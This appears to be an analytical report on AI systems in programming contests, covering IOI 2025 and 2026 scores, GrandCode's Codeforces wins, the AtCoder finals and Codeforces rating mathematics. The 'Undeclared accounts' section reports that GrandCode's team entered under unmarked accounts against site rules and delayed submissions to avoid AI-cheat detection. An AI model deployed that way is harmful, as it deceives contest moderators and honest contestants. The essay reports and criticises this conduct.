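The arrangement was also rather improvised. According to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), the president apologised at the assembly of national delegations for not having told delegates about the AI competition. He said four companies were taking part online, while the committee's minutes mention two, starting an hour after the students. In a straw poll, a solid majority of delegates were "mostly okay" with going ahead the next day, though several were angry about the lack of transparency.

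AI companies were paying to take part, in amounts the treasurer called substantial, and OpenAI had become a sponsor of the olympiad. These financial ties are a good reason to want independent supervision, but they are unlikely to have affected the scores, since a computer grades the programs.

OpenAI also said its system had beaten all other AI entrants. This is hard to check because the committee told companies not to mention each other in their announcements, and a company with a poor result had no need to publish it.

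### From the 49th percentile to sixth place

A year earlier, o1-ioi had scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. The 2025 system scored 320 points more and placed in the 98th. OpenAI had changed its models and its selection strategy, and the problems were different too. OpenAI's earlier tests on the 2024 problems make it possible to roughly separate the effects of these changes.

Better selection can't explain most of the rise. Even if o1-ioi had submitted all 10,000 of its programs for each problem, it would have scored only 362.14, far below 533. The 2025 selection strategy was also much simpler than o1-ioi's, which used hand-tuned scoring of clusters.

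Better models made a larger difference, since o3 scored 395.64 on the same 2024 problems within the limit of 50 submissions.

The problem set accounts for some of the rest. The gold threshold rose from about 360 points in 2024 to 438.30 in 2025, so strong contestants found it easier to collect points. Subtracting the threshold gives a crude correction:

| System | Problems | Score | Points above gold threshold |
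|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 213 | −147 |
| o3 | 2024 | 395.64 | +36 |
| OpenAI's 2025 entry | 2025 | 533.29 | +95 |

By this measure, the improvement was about 242 points rather than 320, and three quarters of it came with o3, which OpenAI had tested months before the Bolivian olympiad. The last 60 points are the least certain, because they could reflect better models, but OpenAI may also have used far more computing power than it did for o3, which wrote 1,024 programs per problem.

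### Open-weight models on the same problems

After the 2025 olympiad, other teams ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its six problems. Three teams reported scores above the gold threshold and, unlike OpenAI, published their methods.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 446.75 using a procedure called GenCluster. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 492 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek's model that reasons for longer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 439.28 for a small NVIDIA model, less than a point above the gold-medal threshold.

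| Problem | Hengxi Liu | OpenAI | DeepSeek | GenCluster | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| Triple Peaks | 100 | 75.29 | 82 | 87.66 | 88.53 |
| World Map | 100 | 93 | 72 | 72 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Migrations | 91.23 | 65 | 55 | 22.09 | 28.75 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Total | 591.23 | 533.29 | 492 | 446.75 | 439.28 |

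These scores would have placed DeepSeek's model tenth and GenCluster 26th. They also make OpenAI's unsupervised score easier to believe, since a downloadable model came within about 40 points of it four months later.

GenCluster used gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all. It also wrote test inputs, and the team grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi.

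The new step was a tournament between these clusters. Each cluster was represented by its program with the longest chain of thought. The model compared these programs in pairs and picked a winner from each pair. Each cluster faced ten randomly chosen opponents, and clusters were ranked by their number of wins. GenCluster then started with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and submitted one program at a time from the top-ranked clusters. Once a subtask had full marks, GenCluster moved on to the next.

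Samadi and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same programs:

| Selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

Submitting from the largest clusters, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. On the hardest subtasks, correct programs are too rare to form a large cluster, so the largest cluster is more likely to contain programs that share a mistake.

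The result for the longest chains of thought is more puzzling, because o3 had passed the gold threshold on the 2024 problems with the same rule. The rule also worked for DeepSeek, which generated 500 programs per problem and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. But DeepSeek had first removed programs that failed the examples and answers in which the model reported that it couldn't solve the problem. Without such a filter, many of the longest chains could come from attempts where the model was stuck. The models also differ, and neither team tested the other's rule on its own model.

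DeepSeek's approach used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) than GenCluster. GenCluster used about 7.3 billion to generate its programs and as many again for the tournament. DeepSeek's 3,000 answers, each limited to about 128,000 tokens, can't have used more than 400 million. The difference in cost may have been smaller, because a token from a larger model costs more.

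GenCluster's score comes from a single run and is eight points above the gold threshold, so another run might have fallen below it. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster averaged 332.27 points.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Its results were uneven. It scored less than half marks on Souvenirs, which all the other systems in the table solved, but full marks on World Map, where OpenAI's system lost seven points.

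Its predecessor, a 14-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scored only 343.37 overall but got 90.37 on Triple Peaks, 15 points more than OpenAI's entry. The model wrote 20 programs per round for up to 50 rounds, using feedback from each round in the next. Part of Triple Peaks asks for a construction that contestants can improve gradually, and repeated revision seems to have helped the small model a great deal there.

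A model tested after a contest may have already seen the problems. This risk is negligible for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released within days of the olympiad, but harder to rule out for the other two models, which came out four and seven months later.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

In September 2025, AI companies also announced results from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three share one computer for five hours and get no partial credit. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that their system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model, which could run code but had no internet access. An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, working remotely under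 the organisers' guidance and starting ten minutes after the humans. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Nemotron-Cascade 2 later also solved 10. These results support the olympiad scores, and OpenAI's result was better than its sixth place in Bolivia. One likely reason is that solving 12 problems in five hours rewards speed more than solving the olympiad's three, especially when each human team has only one computer.

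### NVIDIA's run during the 2026 olympiad

The next olympiad took place in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, in August 2026. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points in a field of nearly 400 contestants. A team at NVIDIA ran its own system on the same problems during the contest and scored 535.4, which was 37 points more than Xu and 174 more than the gold threshold of 361.12. As far as Ficek and colleagues know, no AI system had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

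The team fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and is the largest model in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 series. The training data consisted of solutions, with their reasoning, written by GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On the 2025 olympiad problems, with one program per problem, the fine-tuned model scored 59.4% of the points. An earlier version trained on solutions from a DeepSeek model scored 50.7%, and the original Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 45.5%.

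GLM-5.2, the teacher model, scored 66.0% on this test, so the student model was still weaker. NVIDIA's high score in Tashkent therefore depended a lot on how the team used the model during the contest.

The team stored the model's parameters with fewer digits of precision so that it could produce more programs in the time available. This made the model write 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-program score from 59.4% to 52.8%. The team judged that the extra attempts would more than make up for the lower quality of each one.

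The contest procedure, called GenCorrect, had five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, and the system chose ten to submit. To vary the submissions, it first picked ten programs in turn, each the least similar to those already picked. It then grouped the remaining programs around these ten and submitted a representative from each group. It measured similarity by comparing code, whereas AlphaCode and GenCluster had compared outputs.

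The judge returned a score for every subtask, just as it does for human contestants. GenCorrect kept a record of the best score so far on each one. For subtask t after round r, this is

A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), best score on t among the programs submitted in round r)

with A_0(t) = 0. The next prompt included these scores and several earlier programs, and it told the model to choose one subtask that still had points to gain.

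Suppose the pair-sum problem gave 30 points for lists of up to 2,000 numbers and 70 for the full version. If the first round produced only slow programs that try every pair, the record would show scores of 30 and 0. In the second round, the model could use that record to look for a method fast enough for the longer lists instead of writing the slow program again.

In the last round, the team generated 1,000 programs per problem. The model wrote test inputs and a scoring script for each problem, and the system used these to choose the final ten submissions. In total, the system could write up to 1,800 programs per problem and submit 50 of them.

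Feedback had already raised scores on the 2025 problems, where the version trained on DeepSeek's solutions averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five, passing the gold threshold in the third. The team used these problems to choose its settings for Tashkent, so a high score on them is less impressive than one on new problems. The 2026 problems were not yet public when the system attempted them.

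The team also repeated the test five times after the contest, using the standard procedure without the enlarged last round. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.72, so the live score of 535.4 doesn't look like a fluke. The worst run would have finished three points behind Xu, so the victory was likely but not certain.

NVIDIA's run was unofficial, and nobody from the IOI supervised it. Ficek and colleagues say they used the contest's submission platform, had no internet access and kept to the human limits on time and submissions. Their detailed account of the method and the five repeat runs make the result more credible, but readers again have to trust that nobody helped the system during the contest.

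The hardware was also far from equal, as Ficek and colleagues accept. The system had up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which would come to 7,600 chip-hours if it used all of them for both five-hour sessions. The result shows that a well-equipped team could beat the best student within the contest's time limit, but not what a single copy of the model could do.

### Full marks in October 2026

Within about ten weeks, other systems had scored full marks on the 2026 problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports 600 out of 600 for a system that uses separate sessions for solving, reviewing and verifying. Codeforces graded the system's programs on hidden tests.

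In *IOI* (2026), a test by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on three years of olympiad problems, including those from 2026. Each model worked in a general-purpose coding program, where it could write and test code but had no access to the public internet. It had to submit one final solution per problem and, unlike a human contestant, received no feedback on its score before submitting.

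Gemini 4 Argon averaged $5.31 and 24 minutes per test, and GPT-6 Astra averaged $6.50 and 32 minutes. At that pace, either model could have finished three problems well within a five-hour session. This is a much better score than NVIDIA's run achieved in August, with far less equipment.

Vals AI ran the test after the contest, so the problems might have been in the models' training data. Vals AI says the 2026 problems came out only after the models had been trained, which rules this out for the newest set if the dates are right. Many models also did worst on the 2026 set of the three, which may be because their training data included some of the older problems or because the 2026 problems are harder.

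Few of the 46 models on the list came close to these two. Scores ranged from 2% to 100%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 51.83%. A full score, like first place in a Codeforces round, sets only a lower limit on ability, so the olympiad problems can no longer show which of the two leading models is better.

### Comparing one olympiad with another

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 in 2025, which would have placed sixth, and NVIDIA's scored 535.4 in 2026, which would have placed first. The winning human score fell by 93 points between the two years and the gold threshold by 77, most likely because the 2026 problems were harder or gave less partial credit.

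The format also changes. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which used the 2026 problems in a later experiment, notes that two of them, Classroom Game and Partition, required separate programs that shared the limit of 50 submissions. Contestants therefore had fewer attempts at each part.

Placings correct for much of this, because humans and AI systems face the same problems, but they are still a rough measure. The human field changes from year to year, and at least 11 countries were missing in Bolivia when the 2025 meetings began. The number of points between places also varies. In 2025, the 41 points between OpenAI's system and DeepSeek's covered four places, while the next 45 points, down to GenCluster, covered 16.

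A more basic difficulty is that different problems are hard for AI systems and for people. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5, writing one program per attempt, with human contestants on selected olympiad tasks. The model's standing against the humans changed sharply from task to task, although the average human score barely changed. An AI system could therefore rise or fall several places depending on which tasks the organisers set. The model also did worse on the newer tasks, perhaps because its training data included solutions to the older ones.

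Running different models on the same problems under the same rules avoids most of these difficulties. Ficek and colleagues did this with the 2025 set, taking one program per problem and averaging over many runs. gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored about 244 points, and GLM-5.2, from 2026, scored about 396. Neither a change of problems nor a selection strategy explains the 152-point gap, although the newer model had more opportunity to learn from published solutions.

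## AI systems in first place on Codeforces and AtCoder

In March 2026, five months before NVIDIA's system outscored the best student on that year's olympiad problems, an AI system called GrandCode entered three ordinary online contests on Codeforces. DeepReinforce, its developer, reports that it won all three. A few months after those rounds, an OpenAI system beat the human finalists in an exhibition match at AtCoder, a Japanese contest site.

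### GrandCode's three rounds

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, report that the system solved every problem in all three rounds. They give two scores for each.

| Round | Date | Division | Score from one account | Combined score | Time to finish on one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 21 March | 2 | 8,334 | 9,269 | 51 minutes |
| 1088 | 28 March | 1 and 2 | 15,008 | 16,511 | 101 minutes |
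| 1089 | 29 March | 2 | 9,506 | 11,596 | 57 minutes |

The combined score adds up points from separate submissions, each made as soon as a solution was ready, and no single account in the standings had that score. For the lower score, the team submitted the full set from one account after the human contestants had nearly finished. It waited because Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and checks those near the top most closely. According to the paper, GrandCode came first even with the lower score.

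The scoring formula shows how long the team waited. *Codeforces Round 1087 (Div. 2) Announcement* (OtterZ, 2026) gives the hardest problem an initial value of 3,000 points, which falls by 12 points a minute in a two-hour round. GrandCode's 2,844 points therefore mean it solved the problem after 13 minutes. By the same calculation, its slowest solution in that round came at 21 minutes, half an hour before the single account finished.

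Round 1088 was harder. Judging by the point values that Proof_by_QED (2026) announced, GrandCode needed 94 of the 150 minutes for the last problem and solved another after 37 minutes and three failed attempts. Li, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may omit some penalties for failed attempts. They think the effect is small because no problem took more than four attempts, which limits the missing penalty to 150 points per problem.

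The choice of rounds is a more serious limitation. Two of the three were Division 2 rounds, although some stronger contestants took part out of competition. Only Round 1088 was rated for everyone, and Gennady Korotkevich competed in it. The paper's claim that GrandCode consistently beats all human participants, including legendary grandmasters, therefore depends mostly on one contest.

### Training during the contest

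GrandCode's main solver is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model. A small classifier first sorts each problem into one of five difficulty levels. For an easy problem, the solver writes many programs in parallel, and the system submits one that passes its own tests.

For a harder problem, a smaller model generates conjectures that might lead to a solution. The system checks each conjecture against a brute-force program on small inputs and adds those that pass to the solver's prompt. In the pair-sum problem, the smaller model might conjecture that if the smallest and largest numbers add up to more than the target, the largest number can't be part of any solution. This conjecture would pass the brute-force check on every short list.

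If the solver still fails, it trains on that one problem while the contest is running. A program that disagrees with brute force on small inputs gets a reward of zero. One that agrees gets a higher reward the faster it runs compared with brute force. Since the system needs only one good program, the training gives more weight to the best programs in each batch. The program ranked j-th out of N has the weight

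w_j = e^(−λj) / (e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + … + e^(−Nλ))

With λ = 0, all programs count equally. With λ = 1 and a batch of four, the best program has 64% of the weight and the worst 3%. The team raises λ gradually.

On the team's benchmark of 100 problems, GrandCode's model solved 72 before reinforcement learning, 81 after it and 85 with the extra training on each problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 72. GrandCode did better in the live rounds than its benchmark results would suggest. It solved all 22 live tasks, counting the parts of a split problem separately, although it had failed on five of the benchmark's 20 hardest problems. Feedback from the real judge may have helped. In a test on 50 Codeforces problems, 48 programs that had passed GrandCode's own tests also passed the official ones, and feedback on the failures brought the number to 50.

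### Undeclared accounts

GrandCode's entries broke the rules of Codeforces. In September 2024, MikeMirzayanov banned contestants in rated rounds, including those taking part out of competition, from giving a problem statement to an AI system to get code or a solution. GrandCode used the accounts averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1, whose names don't show that they belong to an AI system. The paper mentions no permission from the site, whereas DeepMind had obtained permission for AlphaCode's simulated contests.

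Codeforces does not seem to have commented publicly on GrandCode, but GrandCode's accounts are missing from the organisers' lists of top contestants. OtterZ's list, posted within a day of Round 1087, starts with DrAsm, and Proof_by_QED's list for Round 1088 starts with turmax, followed by Korotkevich. The site had most likely removed GrandCode's accounts as suspected cheats. Its moderators could act quickly, as a contestant in Round 1088 wrote that the moderators had banned another account 30 seconds after it solved the hardest problem.

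No outsider supervised the system, and the official results no longer show it in first place, so the main evidence for the three wins is the paper's own screenshots. The claim is still plausible, partly because of what happened at AtCoder a few months later with the organisers' knowledge.

### The AtCoder finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals are an annual contest in Japan for some of the world's strongest competitive programmers. OpenAI sponsored the 2026 event and entered a system in an exhibition match against the finalists of the Algorithm Division. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. No finalist won the 600,000 yen prize offered for winning the contest and beating the AI.

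No human solved problems C or E. The runner-up apparently solved the other three problems, which would mean C and E were worth 4,000 points together, almost half of the total.

The system solved the first three problems quickly but failed several times on D and E and had solved neither after two hours. By then, no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E last. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem within an hour.

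This slow finish makes the result more convincing, because the system won by solving problems that the finalists couldn't, not by typing faster. Minaiev said it had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program for using more test-time compute, but he didn't say how much computing power it used. He said that six months earlier it could not have solved most of these problems.

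At the 2025 finals, an OpenAI system came second in the Heuristic Division. It worked for ten hours without human help and led early on, but a contestant known as Psyho overtook it.

Algorithm contests set problems with right and wrong answers, such as the pair-sum problem. A heuristic contest sets a single optimisation task with no practical way to find the best answer, and scores programs by how good their answers are. For example, the task might be to split a list of numbers into 100 groups with sums as equal as possible. Any valid split earns some points, and a contestant can keep improving it until time runs out.

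An AI system has also won a regular heuristic contest. In December 2025, ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest. The task was to plan production with machines that make apples and other machines that make those machines. ALE-Agent called two commercial models more than 4,700 times in total, at a cost of about $1,300 including infrastructure. It built a rough plan and improved it through random changes, some of which rearranged large parts of the plan at once. The problem setter had expected language models to struggle with this task.

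ALE-Agent placed first in one contest, but its results over all its contests gave it a rating of 2592, which would put it 66th among active users. A single first place can come from luck or a suitable problem, and its other results show that it was not yet the strongest contestant.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think at 3455

In February 2026, between ALE-Agent's win and GrandCode's, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for the company's specialised reasoning mode. That is 731 points above o3's 2724, but Google used a different method and did not enter a contest.

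Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on 222 problems from Codeforces contests between April and October 2025. The test used only problems that clist.by, an independent site, rated above 1500, and gave the model a single attempt at each. The company calculated the model's rating itself and doesn't explain the formula. It also gives no cut-off date for the training data, so readers can't tell from the document whether the problems were new to the model.

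Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* also reports the 3455 rating and says the model used no tools. It lists ratings of 2512 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2352 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the three models took the same test, the 943-point gap between the two Google models is easier to trust than the 3455 itself, because any peculiarity of the method would affect both ratings.

Li, Sun and colleagues equate Deep Think's rating of 3455 with eighth place among humans, which is about right. In a copy saved in November 2024, the ranking beside the Codeforces post *Cheater Report in Codeforces Round #855 (Div. 3)* lists 3529 in sixth place and 3446 in seventh. A contestant rated 3455 would have been seventh then, and again in May 2026. But the human contestants earned their ratings in timed live contests, while Deep Think's score, as far as the document shows, does not account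 for time.

A rating this high also depends on a small number of problems. Someone rated 3455 should solve more than 99% of problems rated 2500, so those hardly help to distinguish 3455 from 3700. Suppose that 30 of the problems matter and all are rated 3200. If each problem counts as an opponent under the Elo formula, the rating depends on the number solved as follows:

| Solved out of 30 | Rating |
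|---|---|
| 24 | 3441 |
| 26 | 3525 |
| 28 | 3658 |
| 29 | 3785 |
| 30 | No finite rating |

The first two extra problems add 84 points, but going from 28 to 29 adds 127. Google's formula may behave differently, but any method must estimate a very strong model's rating from its few failures.

### A contestant who always wins

The same thing happens when the opponents are people. A contestant rated R has an expected place of

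1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((R − R_j)/400))

where R_j is the rating of opponent j. The expected place approaches 1 as R rises but never reaches it. The next table applies the formula to an imaginary contest against the ten highest-rated people of November 2024, whose ratings ran from 3386 to 4009.

| Rating | Expected place |
|---|---|
| 3500 | 7.0 |
| 4000 | 2.4 |
| 4500 | 1.11 |
| 5000 | 1.01 |

A contestant rated 4500 would lose to at least one of these ten people in roughly one contest in nine, and a contestant rated 5000 in roughly one in 150. Three wins in a row are consistent with either rating, or any higher one. Human opponents rated 4500 would help distinguish the two ratings, but no human is rated that high.

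Weaker opponents make it even harder to estimate a winner's rating. Against 1,000 people rated 1900, a contestant rated 3100 already has an expected place of about 2. Winning a Division 2 round like this is good evidence of a rating around 3100 or above, but gives very little information about how far above.

Whether a winner gets a finite rating, and what that rating is, therefore depends on the formula. The formula above gives no finite rating, but the version in *When Elo Lies*, which omits the added 1, would rate the winner against these ten people at about 4070. OpenAI's method for o3 gives a finite rating as long as the system loses to somebody in at least one contest.

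A real Codeforces account always has a finite rating, but a constant winner's never settles. Let s be the sum in the formula, so that the expected place is 1 + s. The site takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, which for a winner with a small s is

√((1 + s) · 1) ≈ 1 + s/2

It then finds the rating at which the sum is s/2. Near the top, halving the sum takes a rating increase of 400·log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. The account's rating moves halfway to that value, so each further win adds about 60 points, before the small correction against inflation. After ten more wins, the rating would be about 600 points higher, even if the contestant had not improved.

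### Human contestants who use AI

Some human contestants also submit solutions written by AI, so GrandCode was hardly the only AI used in those rounds. These submissions could distort the ratings that developers measure their models against.

The evidence is mostly complaints by other contestants. SirOcylder wrote that in Global Round 29, in 2025, accounts that otherwise struggled suddenly solved problem G, a mathematical task that suited language models, and pushed many honest Division 1 regulars down the standings. After another Division 1 round, DNR reported that AI had solved at least seven of the problems and that cheaters using AI had beaten Korotkevich in the two latest Division 1 rounds. A commenter guessed that cheaters made up more than a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 rounds, even after the site removed some.

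That figure is only a guess, and nobody seems to have a reliable count. Accusations can also be wrong. ink65536 complains that groups copy and spread other people's code during contests, and that the people who wrote it are then falsely flagged for plagiarism. MikeMirzayanov has admitted that the site can't strictly enforce its rules online or tell whether a contestant is working alone.

Contestants who use AI probably make AI systems look weaker than they are. Suppose a system enters a contest against 1,000 people rated 1800 and finishes behind 100 of them, which corresponds to a rating of about 2180. If 40 of the 1,000 use AI and all finish above the system, about 136 people are ahead of it, and its rating drops by 60 points.

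Far fewer cheaters are needed to lower a system's rating near the top of the standings. A system that finishes fifth in this field would be rated about 2760, but ten additional cheaters ahead of it would push it down to 15th place and a rating of about 2540.

Problem ratings can shift in the same direction. If people use AI to solve a hard problem, it is rated easier than it is, and a model gets less credit for solving it. This, along with any tasks written to defeat AI, may help explain why o4-mini's rating on LiveCodeBench Pro fell in newer rounds.

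Codeforces limits the damage by removing cheaters after a round and recalculating the ratings, as it did after Global Round 29. The correction can take a while, and until then honest contestants enter new rounds with ratings that are too low. Commenters on a post by DuyMinh3005 complained that the site had not recalculated any round since number 1078, though DuyMinh3005 later added that it had now done so.

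The highest ratings have changed little overall. Korotkevich's rating fell from 4009 in November 2024 to 3470 in May 2026, but the average of the ten highest ratings fell by only about 70 points. One person's fall could have many causes, and the small drop in the average doesn't suggest that AI use has seriously deflated the top ratings.

AtCoder has also tightened its rules. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended its restrictions on generative AI to the AGC, a series of algorithm contests. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) added restrictions for short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026. AtCoder still allows certain code-completion features because it thinks they don't replace the contestant's own ideas.

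This problem is minor for o3's rating of 2724. OpenAI's test contests ended in August 2024, two weeks before the release of o1-preview, and a contestant who cheated with GPT-4o, which was rated 808, would have gained little in a Division 1 round. Deep Think's test problems, however, date from April to October 2025, when cheaters could use much stronger models.

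## How many years of earlier progress the rise to o3 represents

o3's estimated rating in December 2024 was 1,486 points higher than AlphaCode's in February 2022. AlphaCode 2 had already covered part of that distance by December 2023, so some further rise was to be expected. Whether o3 was a break depends on how far it exceeded the level that the earlier pace would have produced by that date.

### AI Impacts' measure

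AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to express such an excess in years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. Its measure is

years ahead = (new level − last level) / v − t

where v is the yearly rate of progress before the jump and t is the number of years since the last data point.

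In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Gaining those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the development came 95 years early. Equivalently, the old rate would have brought the technology to 610 by now, and the remaining 190 units would have taken another 95 years.

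AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large". Its rules for choosing the earlier trend matter a good deal here:

- A jump needs at least two earlier data points, because otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.
- The old rate is the average between the first and last points of the chosen period, not the slope of a best-fit line.
- The trend is assumed to be linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else.
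- One unusually fast step doesn't start a new trend. The new, faster trend begins only after two such steps in a row.

A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or don't fit a consistent curve, a new point off the trend line is not very surprising.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies the measure to 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. One of the largest came from nuclear weapons, which represented roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are weak evidence of how common jumps are in technology generally.

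Nobody seems to have published this calculation for the Codeforces ratings of AI systems. The results below are newly calculated from published ratings and are not findings by AI Impacts.

### From AlphaCode through AlphaCode 2 to o3

AlphaCode's rating was 1238 and o3's was 2724. AlphaCode 2 has no published rating, so the calculation needs an estimate, and three are worth trying.

The lowest estimate of AlphaCode 2's rating is 1478. Google DeepMind estimated that the system did better than 85% of contest entrants, and 1478 is the 85th percentile in the table of human ratings that Quan and colleagues compiled for CodeElo. The highest estimate is 1900, because Google DeepMind also placed the system between two titles whose boundary is at that rating. A middle estimate is 1650.

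With the middle value, the rating rose 412 points from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2 in 22 months (1.83 years), or 225 points a year. At that rate, the best system would have reached 1875 one year later, in December 2024. o3 was 849 points higher, and 849 divided by 225 is 3.8, so o3 arrived 3.8 years ahead of the trend.

| AlphaCode 2's assumed rating | Gain on AlphaCode | Points a year | Predicted for December 2024 | o3's excess | Years ahead |
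|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1478 | 240 | 131 | 1609 | 1,115 | 8.5 |
| 1650 | 412 | 225 | 1875 | 849 | 3.8 |
| 1900 | 662 | 361 | 2261 | 463 | 1.3 |

A higher rating for AlphaCode 2 implies faster earlier progress and a smaller rise to o3. Both reduce the number of years that the rise represents, so the estimate varies widely with the rating assumed. If AlphaCode 2 were rated 2200, o3 would have been exactly on the earlier trend.

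None of the three results reaches ten years, but the lowest estimate comes close. If AlphaCode 2 were rated 1450 instead of 1478, o3 would count as a substantial jump. That 28-point difference is far smaller than the error in any of these ratings, so the ten-year threshold is a poor test of whether the jump was substantial.

The ten-year threshold is also odd for a field that moves this fast. At 225 points a year, a system in December 2024 would have needed a rating of about 4,120 to be ten years ahead, which is higher than the top human rating of 4,009 a month earlier. AI Impacts mostly studied trends that ran for decades or centuries, where ten years is a short time. In competitive programming, o3's arrival almost four years early was a big surprise, even though it falls well below the threshold.

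The more serious problem is that the trend before o3 rests on only two points. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the data can't show whether earlier progress was steady. Two is the minimum AI Impacts requires, and one of these two is a guess, so it would be hard to call the jump robust.

### The most plausible rating for AlphaCode 2

The three estimates are not equally good. The figure of 1478 combines data on two different groups, since Google DeepMind's 85% refers to contest entrants and CodeElo's table covers everyone with a public rating. Entrants appear to be stronger on average, so beating 85% of them should take a rating above 1478.

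AlphaCode's known rating provides a check on this estimate. On the same chart, Google DeepMind put AlphaCode ahead of 46% of entrants, which corresponds to a rating of 1014 in CodeElo's table. AlphaCode's actual rating was 1238, 224 points higher. If the table underestimates AlphaCode 2's rating by the same amount, the correct figure is about 1700.

Using the table for both systems also avoids the mismatch. AlphaCode 2's rating of 1478 is then 464 points above AlphaCode's 1014, a gain of about 253 points a year. o3's 2724 is another 1,246 points higher, or 4.9 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves o3 3.9 years ahead. The 8.5-year figure came largely from measuring AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 by different methods.

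The number of problems solved also suggests a rating of about 1700 for AlphaCode 2. It solved 43% of problems and AlphaCode solved 25%, a difference of a little under 1.2 problems per contest. In a round like the hypothetical one used earlier to compare rating methods, with six problems spaced 400 points apart, each extra problem solved adds 400 points to a rating. That puts AlphaCode 2 about 460 points above AlphaCode. This estimate is rough because real problems aren't evenly spaced.

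A rating of 1900 looks too high. In CodeElo's table it is just below the 97th percentile, far above the 85th, and the difference between entrants and users seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Google DeepMind may have been generous in saying "just between" the two titles.

If AlphaCode 2's rating were 1700, o3 would be 3.1 years ahead. Three to four years is therefore the most reasonable estimate for the best available system, though errors in the other two ratings could easily move it outside that range.

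### General models alone

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 were built for programming contests, while o3 is a general model. Comparing o3 with OpenAI's earlier general models avoids that difference. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave GPT-4 a rating of 392 in March 2023, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was rated 808.

Ratings rose 416 points in the 14 months leading up to GPT-4o, or 357 points a year. At that rate, the rating would have risen another 208 points over the next seven months, to 1,016. o3's rating was 1,708 points higher than that, which is equal to 4.8 years of progress at the earlier rate.

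The same OpenAI report gives GPT-3.5 a rating of 260, based on a standard version of ChatGPT. Dating this rating to ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 adds a third early point to the series and gives an average rate of about 376 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. This reduces o3's lead only slightly, to 4.5 years.

These ratings are less reliable than AlphaCode's, so the third point supports the trend less than it normally would. The many zeros averaged into GPT-4's rating lower it, and OpenAI calculated GPT-4o's rating differently. If GPT-4 would have scored 600 under the later method, the earlier pace was only about 178 points a year, and o3's lead grows to slightly more than ten years. On the other hand, replacing GPT-4o's 808 with the 900 from OpenAI's o1-mini chart shrinks the lead to 3.6 years.

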